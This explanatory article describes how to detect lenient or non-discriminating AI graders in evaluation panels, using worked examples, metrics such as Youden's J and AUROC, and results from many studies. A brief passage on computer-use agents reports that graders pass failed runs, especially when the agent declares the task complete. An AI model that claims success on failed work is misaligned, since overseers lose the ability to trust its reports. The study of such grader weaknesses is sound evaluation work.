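# Detecting lenient and non-discriminating AI graders in panels of evaluators

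## What does it mean for an AI grader to be lenient or non-discriminating?

An AI grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or approves the output of a model or a person, such as a chatbot's answer, a student's essay or a record of what an AI agent did on a computer. Research papers usually call it an "LLM judge". Typical jobs include rating summaries, checking whether a response is safe and labelling data. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes AI graders as common in machine learning and spreading into the social sciences, because they are cheap, flexible and easy to run at scale. Human judgement remains the usual standard of comparison.

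Because any one grader may be biased, evaluators often use a panel: they have several AI graders score the same items, then average the scores or count the votes. A panel only helps if its members' verdicts carry information about quality. A grader that gives everything an 8 contributes nothing to a ranking, and one that approves everything adds a "pass" vote to every item, good or bad. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine graders' verdicts, used a panel of 11 models for numerical scores and a panel of 20 for yes-or-no labels and comparisons. It first excluded any numerical grader whose scores never varied, but this filter would keep a grader that gave nineteen 8s and one 7.

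A grader can pass or fail an item, score it on a scale, or choose the better of two answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls absolute scoring "direct assessment" and the choice between two answers "pairwise comparison". Leniency is mostly a problem for pass-or-fail verdicts and scores, because a grader that adds two points to every answer still picks the same winner in a pairwise comparison. A grader that can't tell good answers from bad is unreliable in pairwise comparisons too, since it chooses at random or follows a habit such as always taking the first answer.

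Calling a grader lenient requires a reference to compare it with. A gold label is a verdict that evaluators treat as correct because human experts gave it or because of how someone built the item, for example by planting an error in a sound answer. Gold labels can be wrong. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 AI grader set-ups with ratings from people who reported experience in the relevant occupation. Each response had only one such rating, so Lyu and Thompson treat the workers as a reference to match and do not claim that they are right.

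### Four graders and six items

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines severity as a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. A lenient grader is one that tends to score high. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how strongly a grader's scores respond to real differences in quality. Suppose four graders score the same six items from 1 to 10, with half points allowed and a pass mark of 6. The accurate grader's scores equal the gold labels.

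| | Accurate | Adds two points | Squeezes the scale | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Item B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Item C | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Item D | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Item E | 7 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Item F | 8 | 10 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Average error | 0 | +2 | 0 | +4 |
| Average absolute error | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Correlation with gold labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
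| Spread, relative to gold labels | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Items passed | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A grader that adds two points to every score is only lenient. It ranks items correctly and gets the gaps between them right, and anyone who knows about the two points can subtract them. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses five AI graders, does roughly this by estimating each grader's leniency as a constant and subtracting it. Leniency and discrimination are also separate in human examiners. *How Examiners of Different Severity Grade Candidates of Different Ability* (Martinez, 2009) simulated ratings on a four-point scale from oral examination data, and both lenient and severe examiners could tell strong candidates from weak ones. Lenient examiners gave the most able candidates mostly 4s and the weakest mostly 3s. Severe examiners gave the most able mostly 3s, and gave the weakest no 4s and only 35% 3s.

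The grader that approves everything is also lenient, by four points on average, but correcting its leniency doesn't help it rank the items. Subtracting four points from each score gives every item a 5, which makes the average correct but leaves item A tied with item F. A grader can therefore be non-discriminating without being lenient. One that gave every item a 5 to begin with would have no average error but would be just as useless for ranking.

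Compression means a grader uses a narrower part of the scale than the differences in quality warrant. The squeezing grader has the right order and the right average, but it puts the items half as far apart as they should be. Its error therefore depends on quality. Item A gets 1.5 points too many and item F gets 1.5 too few, so adding the same constant to every score can't correct both. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a grader that was severe and also compressed its scores, which were 1.02 levels too low in the lowest band of quality and 1.63 levels too low in the highest.

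Compression does more harm when the grader reports its scores more coarsely. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, model a grader that maps the full 1–10 scale proportionally onto a narrower band from L to H, which shrinks a true difference d to d(H − L)/9. If the grader reports one decimal place, two papers need a true gap of at least 0.9/(H − L) to differ visibly, which is 0.3 points for a band three points wide. With whole-number scores, they would need a gap of three points. Li and colleagues had Google's Gemini score 246 articles from leading journals, and the scores averaged 8.3 with a standard deviation of only 0.50, though articles that have all passed peer review at such journals may well be close in quality. Compression also makes random variation more damaging. A half-point variation in a grader's scores from run to run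 can swap items D and E in the squeezed column but not in the accurate one.

A grader can also easily appear to compress scores when it doesn't. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 AI graders scored 977 Portuguese exam essays from 0 to 1,000. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the human did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this apparent compression would occur with any second grader, because sorting essays by a noisy human score fills the top group partly with essays that human happened to overrate, and a new grader will tend to score those lower. Sunkavalli therefore checked four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorting by the first rater's scores and measuring the AI graders' error against the second's. Compression was still clear on two sets, absent on one and reversed on the other.

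A ceiling effect occurs when scores pile up at the top of the scale, so that good work and better work get the same score. Leniency can cause one. Suppose the table had a seventh item with a gold label of 10. The lenient grader would have to give it 12, but the scale stops at 10, so the new item ties with item F. Adding two points didn't change the ranking in the middle of the scale, but at the top it hides the difference between items. A simple symptom is a high share of items with the maximum score. In one comparison in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), that share was about a third when the evaluation ran in English and 14.3% when it ran in Chinese, so it seems worth measuring in the setting where the grader will be used.

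### Why correlation misses leniency

According to Chehbouni and colleagues, people who validate an AI grader typically report its correlation with some reference measure. The standard version, Pearson correlation, subtracts each rater's average and divides by that rater's spread, so adding a constant to every score or compressing all scores by the same factor doesn't change it. The first three graders in the table therefore all have a correlation of exactly 1. The grader that approves everything has zero spread, so its correlation is undefined.

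Graders can correlate similarly with human scores while differing widely in leniency. In Sunkavalli's results, 12 graders' average scores on the same essays spanned 219 points, from 189 below the human reference to 30 above it, yet all 12 correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Rank-based measures also miss differences in leniency. In an example from Lyu and Thompson, a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 on a nine-point scale where 7 means usable, and an AI grader rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both put the summaries in the same order, but the worker would use three of them and the grader would accept none.

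Average error does detect the shift. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports two versions of it alongside correlation. Signed bias is the average of the grader's score minus the human score, so it is positive for a lenient grader. Mean absolute error is the average size of the differences, ignoring their direction. The squeezing grader shows why one might want both. It scores weak items too high and strong items too low, so its errors cancel and its signed bias is zero, but its mean absolute error is 1.

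A small signed bias can be misleading. Lyu and Thompson found that GPT-OSS-120B scored responses an average of only 0.12 points above the workers on a nine-point scale. But its scores had 0.83 times the workers' spread and clustered near the acceptance line, so it accepted 78.4% of responses, while the workers accepted 61.1%. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly constant scores. Its bias seemed moderate at +0.91 points, but it accepted 97.9% of responses and showed a preference in only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers had scored differently.

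Discrimination has to be measured separately from leniency, and the common measures capture somewhat different things. *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (2026), which covers 16 AI graders of generated video, measures it as the gap between a grader's average scores for the best and worst videos. The squeezing grader loses half its discrimination on this measure, because its scores for A and F differ by three points when they should differ by six. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* uses AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen good item outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. The squeezing grader gets a perfect AUROC of 1 because only the order of the scores matters, while the grader that approves everything gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

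### From errors to pass rates

For pass-or-fail verdicts two rates describe a grader. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good items that it approves, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad items that it rejects. Youden's J combines them:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

A perfect grader has J = 1. When J = 0, good and bad items have the same chance of approval, so the verdict gives no information about quality. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that J can go as low as −1, in which case one should reverse the verdicts.

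In the table, items D, E and F are the good ones. The lenient grader approves all three but also approves C, so its TPR is 1, its TNR is 2/3 and its J is about 0.67. The squeezing grader rejects every bad item but wrongly fails D, so its J is also about 0.67. Both graders rank the items perfectly and lose a third of J only because the pass mark stayed at 6. If it moves to 8 for the lenient grader and to 5.5 for the squeezing one, J returns to 1 for both. The grader that approves everything has a J of 0 at any pass mark.

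Now let g be the true share of good items in a batch. Good items that pass make up g·TPR of the batch. Bad items are 1 − g of the batch, and a share 1 − TNR of them slips through. The pass rate that the grader reports is therefore, on average,

observed pass rate = g·TPR + (1 − g)(1 − TNR)

Collecting the terms in g gives (1 − TNR) + J·g. This is a straight line whose intercept is the rate at which the grader passes bad items and whose slope is J. If two systems have true shares g₁ and g₂, the intercept cancels and the observed difference is J·(g₁ − g₂). Collot and colleagues argue for J on the grounds that the grader multiplies every real difference between two systems by J. Someone who knows TPR and TNR well can solve the formula for g, provided J is not close to zero.

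Suppose a grader has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, so J = 0.21. These are round figures from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 models on feedback to student programmers. Suppose also that 92.5% of a system's answers are good, about the level in that study, and that an update lowers this to 80%.

- Before the update, the grader passes 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75, or about 94.4%.
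- After it, the grader passes 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75, or 91.8%.

Bad answers have become more than two and a half times as common, but the reported pass rate has fallen by only 2.6 points. With 500 answers graded before the update and 500 after, accurate verdicts would show the true fall of 12.5 points, which is nearly six times its standard error (the typical size of chance variation). The reported fall is only about 1.6 times its own standard error, and many teams would reasonably attribute it to chance. The rejections are not much help either, because before the update the grader rejects about 56 answers in every 1,000, and 37 of those are good.

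*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a grader with a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0 reports a pass rate of 100% whatever the true quality. The paper also points out that an imperfect grader can understate quality. The observed and true pass rates are equal when the true rate is g = (1 − TNR)/(2 − TPR − TNR), which is about 94.9% for the less extreme grader described earlier. When the true rate is below that level, the observed rate is too high. When it is above, the observed rate is too low, because the grader rejects more good answers than it passes bad ones.

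All this assumes that the grader has the same TPR and TNR for both systems, an assumption that can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J separately for two models' answers to the same biology questions. With Mistral Large as the grader, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When J differs between systems, the difference in their raw pass rates can change sign as well as shrink. On mathematics questions, where the two values of J were closer (0.40 and 0.52), the models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but their raw pass rates differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

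### Accuracy when bad items are rare

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label, can favour a grader whose verdicts carry no information. If 92.5% of items are good, a grader that approves everything is 92.5% accurate. The grader with J = 0.21 approves 96% of the good items and catches a quarter of the bad ones, but its accuracy is lower, at 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 90.7%.

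Collot and colleagues give a less extreme case from safety testing, in which 8.3% of 1,000 responses contained violations. One grader caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the acceptable responses. Another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader was more accurate overall (90% against 85%) because most responses were acceptable, but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49) and would preserve more of any real difference between two systems.

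They recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. This equals (J + 1)/2, so it ranks graders exactly as J does, and a grader that approves everything scores 50%. In 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, choosing by balanced accuracy led 75.2% of the time to the grader that best ranked five AI systems, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. The simulation drew the graders' error rates at random from the full range from 0 to 1. Real graders that approve most items, on batches where most items are good, are close to the worst case for plain accuracy, so the gap could well be larger in practice.

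## How often are AI graders lenient, and what makes them so?

The round figures for the lenient grader in the earlier example come from a large test of leniency that Jain and colleagues published in October 2025. They had 14 models write feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then graded all the feedback, line by line, as valid or invalid. Each grader saw the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results, and had to list the student's mistakes before grading the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the error rates are based on that feedback.

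Most graders approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The graders also tended to miss the same invalid feedback. More than a quarter of it got past all 14 graders, and only 2% was caught by all of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%). Its J was 0.37, against 0.21 for a grader at the round figures, so it was clearly better at telling valid from invalid feedback. But because so little of the feedback was invalid, its accuracy would be only about 82%, well below the more lenient grader's. The worst single estimate in the study was too severe. One grader put the share of valid feedback from Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, when the experts' figure was 92.8%.

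### A grader that approves when in doubt

An earlier study had already found leniency on a much easier task. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had 11 language models mark short answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answers in front of them. They summarised each grader with a simple model. The grader reaches the right verdict with probability k, and in the remaining cases it says "correct" with probability q. (The letters are simplified here.) This gives

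TPR = k + (1 − k)q

TNR = k + (1 − k)(1 − q)

Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives J = k. The model therefore describes a grader by its discrimination, k, and its tendency to pass work when it can't tell good from bad, q. The earlier formula for the observed pass rate becomes kg + (1 − k)q, so a grader with a low k has a pass rate close to q whatever it grades.

The table shows four of Thakur and colleagues' estimates and the TPR and TNR they imply. It also shows the reverse calculation for the code-feedback results.

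| Grader | Task | k (= J) | q | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | Trivia | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Trivia | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3-70B | Trivia | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-70B | Trivia | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Grader at the round figures | Code feedback | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Code feedback | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

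Thakur and colleagues estimated q for eight models, and it was at least 0.69 for seven of them. The eighth, JudgeLM-7B, a small model fine-tuned for grading, tended to be strict. GPT-4 Turbo and the typical code-feedback grader have the same TPR, so someone who checked only whether they pass good work would think them equally good.

The model can fit any grader with a J between 0 and 1, so the fit doesn't show that graders guess. But there is some more direct evidence that they approve borderline work. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague, such as "Edward" and "Mary" in a list of Tudor monarchs.

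### Results on newer models

Most measurements from 2026 also find leniency. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders on 1,019 records of AI agents using a computer. Three people labelled each record independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The models, including state-of-the-art ones, shared a tendency to pass failed runs, especially when the agent declared the task complete. A shortage of failures can't explain this leniency, because 57% of the runs had failed.

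Leniency also appears when the correct scores don't depend on human labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), researchers assembled 210 science answers from sentences that either made a required point or said something related that missed it, so each answer's correct score out of 10 was known in advance. The grader's scores were 0.46 points too high on average.

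*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, October 2026) reports more mixed results. Ten recent models graded 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had given to very hard exam questions, with the verified answer supplied. They were right 96.5% of the time, and 68% of their errors were false approvals (wrong answers passed) rather than false rejections (correct answers failed). But the share of false approvals ranged from 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, like GPT-5.6 Terra, made more false rejections than false approvals.

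The share of a grader's errors that are false approvals is an unreliable measure of leniency, because it depends on how many bad items there are to approve. The typical code-feedback grader has a q of 0.95, but on a batch with 92.5% valid feedback, only about 60% of its errors would be false approvals. The share equals q only when half the items are good. The ten models' shares can be compared with one another because the models graded the same answers, but not with those of graders in other studies. For example, *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors of its three best small graders were false approvals, which could reflect either slight or strong leniency.

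Vaugrante and Hagendorff also took the majority verdict as the gold label wherever at least 90% of their grader set-ups agreed. An error that nearly all the graders shared would therefore count as correct. Such errors are probably rare when graders are given the verified answer, but on the code-feedback task this method would have hidden much of the leniency.

Some graders are harsher than people. In Sunkavalli's essay study, most of the spread in average scores lay below the human reference. *UDHRBench* (2026) had models check responses for human rights violations. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable responses, by as much as twenty to one for Fanar, while ChatGPT did the opposite in every set-up. Leniency is therefore a reasonable first guess for a pass-or-fail grader, but it isn't safe to assume for a particular grader and task, and some members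 of a panel can be lenient while others are harsh.

### The wording of the instructions

Prompt wording clearly affects leniency, and researchers have tested it more directly than any other cause. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gave four models a strict safety rubric and then a lenient one for the same items. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". The two rubrics set different thresholds, so these changes aren't errors, but they show that a grader's pass rate depends heavily on what its prompt says about borderline cases.

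Asking a grader to be strict helps only if it was too lenient before. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compares neutral and strict instructions for 17 open-weight models on two computer-science exams. On one exam, 15 of the models gave too many marks under the neutral prompt, and the more a model over-marked, the more the strict prompt tended to reduce its error (r = −0.73). On the other exam, grading under the neutral prompt was sometimes slightly lenient and sometimes severe, and the strict prompt improved none of the 17 models.

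Telling a grader to be lenient seems to change its scores much less than telling it to be strict. *Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry* (2026), which is not the code-feedback study with the same main title, reports average effects across six models. A strict role lowered scores by 0.75 points on Korean essays and 0.61 on summaries, while a lenient role changed them by +0.09 and −0.06. Perhaps graders are already lenient under the neutral prompt and have little room to become more so, but nobody has tested that explanation against the alternatives. The strict role had no clear effect on how well the graders ranked the items.

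More detailed prompts tend to make graders stricter as well. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff replaced a minimal prompt with a long one, the share of errors that were false approvals fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. This sounds like a large improvement, but the total number of errors rose from 406 to 475 in 12,000 verdicts. Multiplying out the shares gives the following counts:

| | Minimal prompt | Long prompt |
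|---|---|---|
| False approvals, all ten models | 330 | 249 |
| False rejections, all ten models | 76 | 226 |
| False approvals, GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 22 |
| False rejections, GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 | 56 |

The long prompt removed about a quarter of the false approvals and tripled the false rejections. With it, GPT-5.6 Terra caught no more bad answers on balance, and looks less lenient only because it rejected more good ones. Some models did catch more bad answers. For example, gpt-oss-120b's false approvals fell from 16 to 4, though its false rejections rose from 9 to 25. The long prompt added rules, a step-by-step procedure and more examples together, so the experiment can't show which of these made the graders stricter.

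A wider spread of scores does not show that a strict prompt works. In a small test described in Overton's University of Idaho article *LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-OSS-120B rated explanations written by four models. The original prompt asked for very critical evaluations, yet most average scores were above 4 out of 5. Telling the grader to be "extremely harsh, but fair" lowered the scores and spread them out. Overton regards this as an improvement, but there were no gold labels, so the extra spread could be noise. The harsh prompt lowered the coherence score of GPT-OSS's own explanations from 4.86 to 3.63, well below that of a model Overton had included as a weak comparison. Relevance scores stayed at 5.00 for three of the four models and fell to 4.99 for the other.

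### The numerical scale

The choice of scale can also shift scores, even after conversion to a common range. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers on 13 scales, with the answers and criteria held fixed. On a set of difficult user requests, its average score, converted to 0–100, was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on both the 0–10 and 0–100 scales, and 88.3 on a 0.3–0.7 scale. On mathematics problems with definite answers, the averages on the 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales were within 1.3 points of one another.

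Scores shifted most on scales with unusual endpoints. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5% of the time, apparently because 7.0 is a round number near the top. That score converts to only 80 out of 100, so the grader looked much more severe.

Kim and colleagues tested a remedy by telling the grader to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. Without this instruction, 64.8% of mathematics scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points. With it, 3.2% did. On the difficult user requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A preference for round numbers seems to explain much of the effect where answers are simply right or wrong, and less of it where the grader has to weigh several qualities. Kim and colleagues leave the underlying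 mechanism open.

The rating scale can shift a grader's scores even if its leniency hasn't changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked models to rate how toxic sentences were, so a higher score was a harsher verdict. Using a scale from −3 to 3 raised the models' ratings relative to people's by an average of 0.31 points (on a converted 1–7 scale). They suggest that the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint, and more detailed prompts reduced the effect. But changing the scale alone moved one set-up's average by 0.93 points, so comparing the leniency of two graders that used different scales would be unwise.

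These experiments show that the choice of scale affects how high the scores are. They provide less evidence about discrimination, because Kim and colleagues report one AUROC for each grader rather than one for each scale. An ordinary scale with a clear description of the top score seems a sensible default, but it may not help a grader that can't tell good work from bad.

### The choice of model and its ability

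Swapping the model changes leniency more than changing the prompt's level of detail or the amount of reasoning. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's pass-or-fail test, swapping the model changed the share of errors that were false approvals by 23.2 percentage points on average, compared with 18.1 for prompt detail and 2.3 for reasoning. Severity can also change between versions of the same model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of versions and found shifts in all five, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point essay scale.

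Graders from different model families differed sharply in leniency on research-level mathematics. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had four models score solutions from 1 to 10. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by AI, five of which were wrong, so half the solutions deserved low scores. The two GPT-OSS graders spread their scores across the scale, while the two Qwen graders, especially the larger one, gave scores close to 10 most of the time.

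Despite this ceiling effect, the larger Qwen grader ranked solutions almost as well as the larger GPT-OSS grader, with an AUROC of 0.695 compared with 0.714. This is probably because Son and colleagues ran each grader 64 times on each solution. If a grader gives one solution a 10 in 60 runs and another a 10 in 50, their averages differ even though a typical single run would show a tie. Running the Qwen grader only once per item would probably give a worse result.

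They also tried two other prompts, one with a 0–7 scale and one asking only whether the solution was correct. The scores changed, but the rankings hardly did, with rank correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. This supports the view that wording changes leniency more than discrimination. However, they ran this check only on the GPT-OSS graders, so it's still unclear whether a better prompt would stop the Qwen graders' scores from clustering at 10.

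Explanations for why some models are more lenient by default than others are mostly conjecture. Jain and colleagues measured this tendency, which they call "agreeableness bias", but didn't test what causes it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been so lenient because the answers it graded came from another Google model. That is plausible, but they had no answers from other companies' models for comparison.

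There is more evidence that a grader's ability to do the task itself matters. In *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), models from early 2025 judged solutions to Olympiad problems that they had failed to solve. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 called correct and incorrect solutions "correct" about equally often, so their J was near zero. In Son and colleagues' later data, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong solutions was much smaller, though not zero, on problems that the grader seldom solved. This is a correlation, and harder problems may also involve subtler mistakes, which would fool a grader whatever its ability.

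Stronger models generally discriminate better. In Kim and colleagues' results on science and mathematics questions, AUROC rose from 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.888 for the 70B version, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.934. But larger Gemma-3 models were only negligibly better, and Qwen3 was no better at 32B than at 8B.

A grader that discriminates better may still lean towards approval. Thakur and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-70B was in doubt less often than Llama-3.1-8B (a k of 0.87 against 0.77) but was more likely to approve when in doubt (a q of 0.90 against 0.82). A strong grader can therefore look well balanced on easy items, where it has few doubts, and be lenient on hard ones. The computer-use results partly fit this pattern. On the 284 hardest runs in Sun and colleagues' test, most of which human annotators had disagreed about, the best grader was less than 70% accurate and the average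 accuracy was 52%.

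## Do high scores show a lenient grader or good work?

The easiest way to look for a weak grader is to examine the scores it has already given, which takes only a few lines of code and no gold labels. This can show that a grader gives high or repetitive scores, but not whether the work deserved them.

### Checks that need only the scores

The table applies five checks to the four graders from the earlier example and to the grader that gave nineteen 8s and one 7. In the formulas, n is the number of items, nₖ is the number that received score k, and pₖ is nₖ/n.

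| Check | Formula | Accurate | Adds two points | Squeezes the scale | Approves everything | Nineteen 8s, one 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top scores | n₁₀/n | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale points used | number of scores with nₖ > 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(x − mean)²/n) | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Entropy, in bits | −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0 | 0.29 |
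| Share of tied pairs | Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1)/(n(n − 1)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |

Each check misses something. The share of top scores misses the grader that approves everything, because that grader gives 9s on a scale that goes up to 10. The share of the most common score would catch it. Entropy measures how unpredictable a grader's next score is, but it ignores the distance between scores, so a grader that uses only 1 and 10 can have the same entropy as one that uses only 7 and 8. Only the standard deviation shows that the squeezing grader compresses its scores. The share of tied pairs is the most direct check for anyone who wants a ranking, because a tie leaves two items unranked. Entropy and the number of scale points used depend on how many items there are, so they are best for comparing graders that scored the same items.

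None of the checks reliably detects leniency. The grader that adds two points differs from the accurate one only in its share of top scores, and that difference appears only because item F happened to reach 10.

The checks are worth running on each criterion separately. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five AI graders score 1,200 responses from AI coaches for dental hygiene students on seven criteria. The responses came from six versions of the coach, which made 42 combinations of criterion and version. Before any other analysis, the researchers looked for missing scores, scores outside the scale, and combinations in which a grader gave every response the same score.

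GPT-6.1 Sol had four constant combinations, more than any other grader, all on instruction following. But it was the strictest of the five graders on correctness, giving the top score to 28.7% of responses, compared with 83.6% for Gemma-4-31B-it and 81.7% for Granite-4.2-30B. A grader can evidently use the whole scale on one criterion and only one point of it on another, and pooling the criteria would hide this difference.

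DeShong and colleagues flagged the constant combinations mainly because they distort later comparisons, and the audit excluded no grader over them. If two graders each gave the top score to a random 95% of responses, they would agree at least 90% of the time without reading any of them. In the dental study, the two commercial graders gave identical scores to 91.8% of responses on relevance, where nearly everything scored 1.0, and to 43.9% on correctness. But their rank correlations on the two criteria were almost the same (0.56 and 0.58).

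### A warning for flat, high scores

Another pipeline automatically flags scores that are high and vary little across criteria. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a company's open-source tool that puts an AI agent through a long adversarial conversation. Three AI graders then score the transcript from 0 to 10 on criteria such as safety and resistance to manipulation. The tool takes the median of the three scores on each criterion, then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those medians. It issues a "plateau" warning when σ is below a threshold ε and μ is above a threshold τ.

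Bousetouane's results for agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 show what the rule responds to. When a large model ran the tests and the grading, the median scores on the five criteria were 7.5, 9, 9.5, 9 and 9. When a small local model did so, they were 8.5, 8.5, 9, 9 and 8.5. The means are almost equal (8.8 and 8.7), but the standard deviation falls from 0.68 to 0.24. With ε at 0.5 and τ at 8, for instance, only the small model's scores would trigger the warning. (These are medians over several runs, whereas the tool applies the rule to one run at a time.)

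Bousetouane lists three possible causes of a plateau: weak adversarial pressure, criteria that were not distinct enough, and graders that smoothed over differences. A fourth possible cause is that the agent did well on everything.

The rule is also little help in judging individual graders. It uses the panel's medians, so it can't identify which of the three graders is too generous. It compares criteria only within one transcript, so it could keep missing a grader that gave every transcript the same mixture of 7s, 8s and 9s. The tool's separate check for dissent misses a lone lenient grader too, because it records only graders who score well below the median, and a lenient one scores above it.

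### Uniformly good work looks the same

An accurate grader would fail most of these checks if all the answers in a batch were excellent. Giving the same graders different material is one way to find out whether the material caused the failures.

Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, studied AI graders in 27 languages. The graders mostly scored human-written reference answers, such as professional translations, from 1 to 5. Scores clustered near the top, with averages above 4.5 on question answering and on most of the translation data. The researchers then had three of the graders score real system outputs for translation and summarisation.

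| Grader | Reference answers: mean | Standard deviation | System outputs: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.35 | 0.68 | 3.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.42 | 0.61 | 3.35 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.31 | 0.72 | 3.32 | 1.18 |

All three graders gave the system outputs lower scores, and those scores were 1.6 to 2.1 times as spread out. Much of the apparent compression therefore came from the material being graded. But as with Overton's harsh prompt, the wider spread doesn't show that the scores were accurate. On a separate set of translations into African languages, which did have human ratings, the graders' rank correlations with those ratings were only 0.22 to 0.46.

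Reference answers can still reveal a severe grader, because good work should not get low scores. With the plainest prompt, Gemma 3 27B gave reference answers an average of 2.29 out of 5, but with other prompts its scores were close to the other graders'. Reference answers can't reveal a lenient grader, because lenient and accurate graders both score good work highly, so detecting leniency requires work that deserves a low score.

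High scores can also be informative when many are averaged. In *ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), four AI graders rated synthetic chat dialogues that portray abuse of women and girls, meant for research on detecting it. Nine systems wrote dialogues from the same 50 character profiles. On a five-point scale, the best system averaged 4.75 and the next three between 4.63 and 4.68. Despite the small gaps, the best system's lead over each of the other eight was far larger than chance would explain (p < 0.0001 in every comparison).

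Averages can differ reliably even when most individual scores tie, as with the larger Qwen grader's repeated runs on mathematics solutions. Suppose a grader gives one system a 5 on 80% of its dialogues and another a 5 on 70%, and gives both a 4 on the rest. If you pick one dialogue at random from each system, the two scores will tie 62% of the time. But with 1,000 dialogues from each system, the difference between the averages of 4.8 and 4.7 is about five times its standard error. A grader with a ceiling effect may therefore be good enough to compare two systems but nearly useless for choosing between two answers.

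Averaging only helps if the scores still vary. On one criterion, how faithfully the dialogues reflected real patterns of crime, the AI graders gave three systems averages between 4.99 and 5.00, and statistical tests showed no significant difference between them. Human annotators rated two of the three systems on a smaller set of ten scenarios and gave them averages of 4.75 and 3.80. Lyu and colleagues think the AI graders favoured short dialogues that closely restated the brief. Ten scenarios are few, but the gap of nearly a full point in the human ratings suggests that the AI graders were too lenient on this criterion. The human annotators also gave high scores across the dataset as a whole, with an average of 4.62, so many of the AI graders' high scores were probably deserved.

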